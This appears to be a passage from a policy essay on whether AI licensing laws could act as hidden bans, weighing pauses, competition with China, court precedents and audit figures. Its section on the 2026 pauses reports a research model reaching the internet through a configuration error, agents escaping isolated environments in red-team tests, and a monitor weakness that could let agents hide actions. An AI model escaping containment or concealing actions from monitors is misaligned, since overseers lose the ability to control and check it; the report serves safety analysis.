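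Other people do want a stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, not one or two. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Sanders and Casar made a similar case for their bill, and Sanders compared AI development to a car racing toward a cliff.

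A licensing rule requires a developer to produce evidence that its model is safe before it can continue. Without the rule, officials who suspect that a model is dangerous have to find the evidence themselves while the developer keeps working. Putting the burden on the developer is sensible because it knows much more about its model than officials do. But if no developer can produce the evidence for any advanced model, the rule stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

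Any stop would also delay the benefits of AI. The president of the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called Sanders and Casar's proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Amodei also takes such delays seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

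Suppose, as an invented figure, that each year of delay led to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one-eighth of a percentage point. People who think the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and that research could halve it, would accept many years of delay, while those who think it is one in 100,000 would reject even a few days. The 10 million is probably too high for a ban that let hospitals and laboratories keep using existing models. Most of the disagreement is over how large the risk is and whether a stop would reduce it at all.

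### Development abroad

Stopping AI development in one country might only change where the danger comes from. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* favors slowing down but concedes that if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, Chinese models would soon catch up and pose the same risks.

How soon Chinese companies could catch up depends on how far behind they are. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In late 2025 and early 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the average lag, which were about seven months for Chinese models and about three for open-weight models from any country. The estimates used different methods and covered different periods, and the lag on standard tests may not match the lag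 in dangerous abilities. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following.

The lag limits how much time a unilateral stop can buy. If American developers stop for D months, Chinese ones start L months behind, and the Chinese continue at their old pace, then:

delay in the world's most capable model = the smaller of D and L

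If Chinese models lag American ones by nine months, a two-year American stop would delay the most capable model by only nine months. By the end of the stop, Chinese models would be 15 months ahead of American ones. The delay could be longer, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have no new ones to copy. It could be shorter if American researchers and investors moved abroad.

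Customers could also switch quickly. Borrowers went to nonbank lenders after the financial crisis, and vapers bought illegal flavors. An American company that could not buy a better American model could download a Chinese open-weight one the same day.

The best reply is that the United States could negotiate a stop that includes China. LawAI thinks that asking China for limits while still restricting its supply of chips would fail. China's best chance of making up for fewer chips is to find better algorithms, partly by using AI to do the research. If it gave that up and still could not buy chips, it would be agreeing to stay in second place. LawAI would instead offer China equal access to chips in exchange for limits on both countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. This would require the United States to give up its lead.

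Lifland would pause first, to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate afterward. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. But a pause would give China a reason to prolong the talks, because every month of negotiation would let its companies catch up.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a mutual slowdown. Trump rejected the idea after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and keep it out of global AI governance. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but much easier than agreeing to stop.

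If advanced AI brings a decisive military advantage, as Trump's remark implies, a country that stopped unilaterally would trade the danger of an accident for the danger of domination by a rival. Racing also carries a military danger. LawAI warns that Chinese leaders might consider attacking the chip factories in Taiwan if they thought the United States was about to gain permanent supremacy.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, disputed the view that nobody can stop a technology this valuable in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or abandoned, including human cloning, geoengineering, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Her list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence about AI, because cloning people never promised much profit and nuclear power declined partly because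 utilities needed fewer reactors.

### Development inside companies

A license that covers only public release would miss dangers like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. A developer that could not sell its best model might still use it to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about the model than if it were on the market.

California's law gives officials only a limited view of such work. According to LawAI, large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but not the assessment itself. LawAI also thinks the attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident, because the law requires something as serious as death, injury or a material increase in catastrophic risk.

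Supporters of a stop can answer that the law should cover training and internal use, and that inspectors should work inside the companies. According to thezvi, outside evaluators get less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An inspector with legal powers could insist on more access, as bank examiners do.

Secret projects are harder to stop, because a small team working on better algorithms does not need a huge data center. A de facto ban would therefore work better against the largest training runs than against research that makes smaller runs more powerful.

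### A jump in progress when the ban ends

Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a stop, so the first model afterward might be far more capable than the last one before it. Suppose the largest feasible training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's middle scenario, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. The first run after a two-year stop could then have about 85 times the effective computation of the last run before it (4.6² × 2²).

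Under the same assumptions, developers would have reached that level in two years if they had not stopped. With the ban, they would skip the models in between, whose failures might have warned them of problems. Losing those warnings could cancel some of the benefit of the extra time, even though the ban would not make the eventual model more dangerous.

The jump would also be smaller if the stop discouraged investment. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips. If their budgets stayed constant and the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, the first run after two years would be worth about eight times as much as the last one (1.4² × 2²). If the ban also slowed research on algorithms, the factor would be even lower.

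Legislators could limit the jump by ending a stop gradually, raising the permitted amount of computation in small steps so that researchers could study each new generation before developers built the next. They could also restrict the supply of computation. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill that would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The halt would help only if other countries did not build the data centers instead.

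### Power in a few hands

A license that only some companies can get would give them an advantage over the rest and give power to the officials who issue it. In *Bern notice*, an opinion piece in The Blaze, Justin Haskins takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that the department Sanders and Casar propose could favor companies with political connections. He would rather leave more of the regulation to the states, because a company that captured one state's regulator would not control the rules for the whole country.

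This objection is stronger against a strict license than against a complete ban. If nobody can train a more capable model, the leading companies can't pull further ahead. Sanders also argues that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" already hold too much power over the future, and without a stop their lead may grow as AI systems do more of the research.

But a complete ban can easily become a partial one. The government might exempt military projects, or let trusted companies use models that the public cannot. Something like this happened for a few days in June 2026, when only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5. Supporters who worry about concentrated power should therefore care as much about the exemptions as about the ban.

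### Access for safety researchers

Amodei's comparison with bacteria can also be used to argue against a stop. If researchers learned little from the weak models of 2023, they might learn too little from today's models to control much stronger ones. A stop would leave them working on models that may not yet have the most dangerous abilities.

The best answer is that researchers still have much to learn from existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight." If researchers ran out of useful experiments during a long stop, an authority could let them train a slightly stronger model in isolation.

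Researchers outside the companies may have more to lose. Many depend on public access or open-weight models, so a law that blocked releases would leave most safety research to the developers' own staff, the people outside researchers are supposed to check. An exemption for safety research would help, but companies could abuse it, because some work, such as making a model more reliable, helps both safety and sales. An authority would have to decide which experiments qualified, and could end up withholding those decisions too.

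### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI had put much of its work on Astra on hold by August 2026. On September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, the company widened the pause and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

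OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to escape from its own research environments. Some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI said none of the routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. It repaired the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. One flaw was in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying error in February without realizing it was a security problem, but had not released the new version, so finding the flaw during the pause also made other companies' computers safer.

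Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

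Anthropic delayed less of its work, but for longer. It pushed back the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Other work continued, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9.

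Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the work is finished. It also notes that in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month. That makes the November announcement less newsworthy but more credible, since a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties.

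A six-week delay in pretraining probably postpones dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks, because researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models while they wait. Lifland's group estimated a median delay of two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The group expected more from a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

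| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period consistently. But the comparison suggests that the activities a rule stops matter at least as much as how long it stops them. A license that held up only large training runs might gain much less time than the length of the wait suggests.

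OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI used this to argue for common rules. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of what it lost by pausing, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced its delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, which could explain part of the rise.

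Engineers were able to find and repair holes in a computer network in a few days because they knew what to look for and could test the result. Alignment researchers have no comparable test yet. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company can stop and restart its most advanced work, but weak evidence that stopping for several years would make superintelligence safe.

### An open ban compared with a hidden one

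A legislature that wanted to stop frontier training could prohibit it or require a license that nobody can get. The two approaches might halt the same work but differ in other ways.

An open ban lets voters know what their representatives have decided. This matters especially for the 2025 statement, which makes public support a condition for ending its prohibition. It would be odd to require public consent for building superintelligence but not for stopping work on it. Voters who supported a license as a form of supervision could reasonably feel deceived if it turned out to be a ban.

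An open ban's scope is not always clearer than a license's. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks, and people can still disagree about which systems it covers. If licenses are required starting at 10^25 FLOP, a developer can tell fairly precisely whether it needs one, but may not know how to get it. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computation would be clear on both points, which is one reason Lifland prefers limits on computation to safety cases.

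An openly declared ban can also be vague about when it would end. The 2025 statement does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* similarly criticizes OpenAI for not saying where the first of its proposed capability limits would be or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. But when a law states a condition, people can at least argue about whether it has been met. If officials never accept an application, developers may not know what would change the officials' minds.

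A license leaves more room for favoritism than an open ban, because officials judge each company separately. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still give the government the power to block models. An open ban that applies to everyone requires fewer such judgments. The Sanders and Casar bill would lose some of that advantage once its pause ended, because its department would then approve models one at a time.

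It is harder to predict how long a de facto ban would last. Such a ban can survive for years because opponents have no single vote to reverse, and England's planning conditions for wind farms lasted nine. But the FDIC's pause letters lost their force within months of a change in leadership, without any action by Congress. A de facto ban on AI seems more likely to end quickly, because the president chooses the people who run most agencies. A president who wanted to win a race with China could appoint officials who approved every application. To end a statutory ban, the president would need a majority in both houses of Congress, but could decline to enforce it.

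### Whether to settle for a license

Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might accept a license with an impossible standard because it sounds moderate and could pass, while an open ban is unlikely to. Licensing would also create an agency with inspectors and access to company records, which would be useful if Congress later wanted to stop development outright. If the danger is as great as supporters fear, being less candid about the ban may seem acceptable.

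The political advantage of a hidden ban is uncertain, however. Congress has not passed a licensing requirement or even the milder FRONTIER Act, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Opponents also examine what bills would do, and Haskins objected to the proposed department partly because it would decide which models may exist. A hidden ban is easier to pass only if people do not recognize it, which is unlikely because large companies employ lawyers to look for such provisions.

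Even if such a licensing law passed, its supporters might not get the halt they wanted. If officials may approve safe models, companies are likely to apply, and courts and presidents may ask why nobody has succeeded. Much as the FDA avoided a literal reading of the drug laws, officials could respond to this pressure by relaxing the standard, perhaps in private. Advanced models would then carry official approval even though the law's designers thought nobody could yet show they were safe.

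A supporter who mainly wants development to stop would therefore do better to ask for a ban that states the conditions for lifting it. A supporter who thinks a stop is impossible could reasonably accept a license as a second choice, if developers can meet its standard and meeting it would reduce the risk.

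## What keeps a license from turning into a ban?

A license is less likely to turn into a ban if the law specifies how applicants can qualify, sets a deadline for officials to decide, and lets someone else overrule them. American courts have required some of these safeguards for licenses that restrict speech or guns. For most other activities, legislators decide whether to include them.

### Licenses for films and bookstores

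In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's film censors by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to them. The state conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film they refused had to sue and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long such a suit took, the first ruling took four months and the final one six.

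The justices saw that few exhibitors would challenge the censors in court. A single film is worth too little to a theater to justify a long lawsuit, and its distributor can show it in other states. The censors' decision therefore "may in practice be final," even if it is wrong. Maryland's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case, although exhibitors probably appealed only when they had a strong argument.

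States could still require a license for films, but only under these conditions:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or ask a court to stop the film.
- The court must decide promptly.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) that 50 to 57 days was too long for censors to take before going to court.

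A deadline for one official does little if another can delay indefinitely. Dallas required its police chief to approve licenses for adult bookstores, theaters and similar businesses within 30 days, but only after other city departments had inspected the premises, and those inspections had no deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990) that the city could not enforce this system against businesses engaged in protected speech. Six justices agreed on that but split over whether the city or the applicant should have to go to court. Three thought the burden could fall on the applicant, because Dallas was checking the general qualifications of businesses instead of censoring particular works, and because a business that needs a license to exist has every reason to sue. The other three would have put the burden on the city.

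Slow courts can cause the same harm as slow officials. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4, L.L.C.* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court said applicants were entitled to a prompt ruling, not just a prompt chance to sue, but it upheld the Colorado city's licensing law on its face.

### Gun permits and abortion clinics

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Assn., Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that gave permits to carry a handgun only to people with a special need for self-defense. In a footnote, the Court accepted the systems in 43 other states, where an ordinary wish for self-defense is enough and officials follow "narrow, objective, and definite standards." It left room to challenge even those systems if long waits or exorbitant fees kept ordinary people from carrying guns, but it did not specify how long a wait or how high a fee would be too much.

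For a few years, courts also judged abortion rules by their effects. A 2013 Texas law required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and clinics to meet the standards for surgical centers. Hospitals often give privileges only to doctors who regularly admit patients, so a doctor could fail to qualify because abortion is safe and rarely puts patients in the hospital. The number of clinics fell from about 40 to about 20 as the privileges rule came into force, and the trial court found that the surgical-center rule would leave only seven or eight.

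In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the medical benefits of these rules against the burden on women and struck down both. Justice Samuel Alito objected that some clinics might have closed for other reasons, such as funding cuts or a doctor's retirement. His objection was fair, but such reasons do not easily explain why eleven clinics closed on the day the privileges rule took effect.

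*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended this test along with the constitutional right to abortion. Courts now uphold an abortion rule if legislators could rationally have thought it served a legitimate purpose. Courts have long applied a similarly lenient test to most business licensing rules, so a developer who was denied an AI license could probably not win by showing that the rule stopped everyone. The developer would have a much better chance if the license restricted speech.

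### How far the speech cases reach AI

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms for training models but not the models' weights. Programmers write algorithms and discuss them with one another, but nobody uses billions of weights to express an idea. The closest case is a 1990s dispute over export licenses for an encryption program. A federal appeals court protected source code, which people can read, but did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine. That ruling never became binding precedent, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech.

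Even when courts treat code as speech, they often let the government regulate what the code does. For example, they have upheld restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. A model's answers may get more protection, because people can use a model to speak and others have a right to listen. Testing whether a model would explain how to make a biological weapon might therefore count as regulating speech by its content. If so, the licensing authority would have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could, since the U.S. Supreme Court has accepted speech restrictions meant to prevent terrorism without proof that an attack was imminent. But Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so the paper may be somewhat optimistic about what courts would allow.

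If the speech cases do apply, it is unclear how much an AI authority would have to prove. An official who judges one model at a time resembles a film censor, which suggests that the government should have to go to court. But a company that has spent billions on a model will sue on its own, like the businesses in Dallas, which suggests the opposite. The answer matters because a safety case gives the developer the burden of proof that *Freedman* placed on the censor.

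The cases are more useful as a guide to drafting licensing laws, because a legislature can adopt a deadline and a quick appeal whether or not the Constitution requires them.

### A standard that somebody can meet

The most important safeguard is a standard with at least one known way to meet it. Before the license requirement takes effect, the authority could publish an example of a safety case it would accept and test the licensing process on an AI model already in use. If officials cannot write such an example, legislators will learn before they pass the law that the requirement would amount to a ban.

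Developers can train a model to pass published tests without making it safer. So the authority could keep some test questions secret but explain in advance what they measure and what score is enough.

The tests also have to stay up to date. According to Mark and Scher, a major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review. That adds up to seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and several companies now replace their best models faster than that. Congress could exempt the tests from some of these steps. It could also let applicants finish under the tests in force when they applied, unless officials gave written evidence of a serious new hazard. This would protect applicants from the kind of midway changes that damaged reactor construction.

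*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) suggests that separate licenses could cover the data center, the training and the release of a model. A developer would then learn about some problems before spending most of its money, but it could also be refused at each stage. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting each license, and the decisions were independent, it would have only a 51 percent chance of getting all three.

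### Deadlines and approval by default

Officials can ignore a deadline that has no consequence. The strongest consequence is approval by default, which the 1938 drug law used. Whether this is wise depends on how much damage a mistake is likely to cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month delay costs the public $500 million in lost benefits. If an unreviewed model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, approving it by default costs $1 billion on average, so waiting is better. If the chance is one in a million, the average cost falls to $1 million, and default approval is better.

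This is a good reason to sort models into tiers by risk. Developers could release weaker models after a fixed period unless officials objected. For the most dangerous tier, if officials missed the deadline, that could count as a refusal, which the developer could appeal. Such a rule would have helped TNB, the bank whose lawsuit failed because the New York Fed had not yet refused it an account. The authority could also have to refund the developer's fee if it missed the deadline.

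Officials can get around a deadline by asking for more information just before it, or by refusing to call an application complete. A law can let them pause the deadline for only one round of questions, unless the answers reveal a new danger.

### What deadlines did to drug review

The best test of decision deadlines comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to meet new targets, including one to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months by 1997. It could meet a target by rejecting a drug or listing its deficiencies, so the targets did not amount to approval by default.

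The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The money for extra reviewers and the review deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Without the extra reviewers, the deadlines would probably have led to more refusals or more careless approvals.

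Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found evidence of carelessness even with the extra staff. The FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, these had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimates were very imprecise. For withdrawals, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

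FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the link. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data and said the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings.

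Rushed reviews are a more likely explanation for the withdrawals than difficult drugs, although there were too few withdrawals to be sure. Drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review, so they might be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been at least as difficult.

Even if deadlines did cause some bad approvals, their benefits may have outweighed the harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn took at most 56,000 under worst-case assumptions. This supports deadlines for drugs, which doctors can stop prescribing when a problem appears. It is weaker support for a deadline on the riskiest AI models, because nobody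 can recall an open-weight model, and a single mistake could do more harm than all the delays combined.

An AI authority could reduce the risk of hasty decisions by letting officials extend a deadline once if they publish their reasons. An auditor could also compare models approved in the final weeks before a deadline with other approved models.

### Reasons, staff and expiry dates

When a refusal comes with written reasons, the applicant knows what to fix and a court has something to review. Favoritism is also easier to detect, because a rejected applicant can compare its refusal with a competitor's approval. Judges may know little about AI, so appeals could go to a panel of outside experts before reaching a court. The authority could keep the details of a dangerous ability secret from the public but still show them to the applicant.

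Smith stresses that the authority would need its own technical staff, enough computing power to run experiments, and the freedom to act quickly. Fees can pay for much of this, but an agency that charges by the hour, as the NRC does, earns more from a slow review. A flat fee avoids that problem but is harder on small companies unless the law lowers it for them. Any fee also makes the agency depend on the companies it regulates, so some public money would help.

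An expiry date forces legislators to vote on whether a rule should continue. Congress has to renew drug review fees every five years, which gives it a regular chance to ask how the reviews are going. But an AI law with an expiry date could lapse during a political dispute unrelated to AI. One remedy is to let only the fees and deadlines expire, while the safety duties continue until Congress changes them.

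### The Price-Anderson Act and the limits of insurance

The Price-Anderson Act shows how a legislature can deal with an insurance problem that no company can solve alone. In 1957, private insurers offered reactor owners at most $60 million of cover. The government promised up to another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the combined $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident costs more than the owner's own insurance covers, all the other reactor owners have to contribute, which gives each company a reason to care about the safety of the rest. The pool and the insurance now come to about $16 billion. So far the system has paid out little, and even Three Mile Island led to only about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

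The liability cap probably mattered a great deal to early builders. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a trial judge's finding that two plants in the Carolinas would probably not have been finished without the cap. The Court upheld the cap, partly because Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if a disaster's damages exceeded it.

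Critics usually object that the cap subsidizes risk, because the public bears any damage above it without charging a premium. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor, but Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. All such figures depend on guesses about the chance of a very large accident.

For AI the cap could distort incentives much more. The model described earlier has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safety measure that halved this risk would save the public $50 million a year on average. A developer whose liability stopped at $16 billion would save only $800,000 a year, so it would not pay more than that for the measure. Removing the cap would not fully solve the problem, because a company that owed $1 trillion would go bankrupt long before it had paid. A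 capped insurance requirement therefore makes sense only together with safety rules that do not rely on the developer's self-interest.

A pool would also be weaker for AI than for reactors. If ten companies each promised $10 billion, together they would cover a tenth of the damage in this example, and one disaster might ruin several of them at once.

### An open conditional ban

Someone who wants AI development to stop can use many of the same safeguards in an openly declared ban. The law would need to state a condition for lifting the ban, name a body to decide whether the condition has been met, and set a date for the legislature to review both.

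A license condition should be something researchers can work toward. "Proof that superintelligence is safe" is too vague. A better condition might be that three independent teams can reliably detect hidden goals that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Passing would not prove that every future model was safe, but everyone could tell whether the teams had passed.

The body that judges the condition should include people who neither work for AI companies nor campaign against them, and it should have to respond to new evidence within a fixed time. California's law on new reactors named a condition and a judge, but required no regular review. A vote every two years would make legislators confirm that they still wanted the ban. They would have to decide in advance whether the ban ends if they fail to vote, which people who fear stagnation will want and people who fear extinction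 will oppose.

An open ban may be harder to defend in court than a license. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, a moratorium could count as a direct ban on speech. The government can justify such a ban only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The attack on Hugging Face has since made the danger more concrete, though it fell far short of that standard. Banning large training runs would probably be legally safer than banning the publication of research, because training is easier to describe as conduct rather than speech.

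### Figures that would reveal a hidden ban

A legislature can also require the authority to publish figures that would help show early whether a license was turning into a ban, though no single figure is conclusive.

| Figure | Warning sign | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | A sharp fall, or none from newcomers | Weak demand or lost subsidies |
| Withdrawals | They rise while refusals stay low | Applicants found faults in their own products |
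| Waiting time | Pending cases get older | A sudden rush of applications |
| Approvals by size of firm | Small firms stop applying or rarely succeed | Mergers, or weaker products |

A simple trigger would have worked for English wind farms. Applications fell from an average of 47 a year before 2015 to two a year from 2016. If the law had required an inquiry whenever applications stayed below half their old level for two years, one would have begun by the start of 2018, more than six years before the planning conditions were abolished. Separating the effect of those conditions from the loss of subsidies would have been difficult, but the government would at least have had to look into the decline.

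Withdrawals should be counted separately because an official who dislikes an application can suggest that the company withdraw it. The company then avoids a public refusal, and the authority keeps its refusal rate low. Companies should be able to tell an auditor confidentially why they withdrew, since they may not want to criticize an authority they expect to deal with again.

Average waiting times can mislead if they cover only finished cases. Suppose ten companies apply on the same day. Four get an answer after three months, and the other six are still waiting after two years. The average for finished cases is three months, but most of the applicants have waited two years. The authority should therefore publish how long each pending application has been waiting.

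Frontier AI has so few developers that percentages won't be very informative, because a single withdrawal could be a large share of the year's total. If the rules set a compute threshold, an auditor could also count the models trained just below it. If several companies train models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and none applies for a license at 10^26, they probably think the license is unobtainable or not worth applying for, and the auditor should ask them which.
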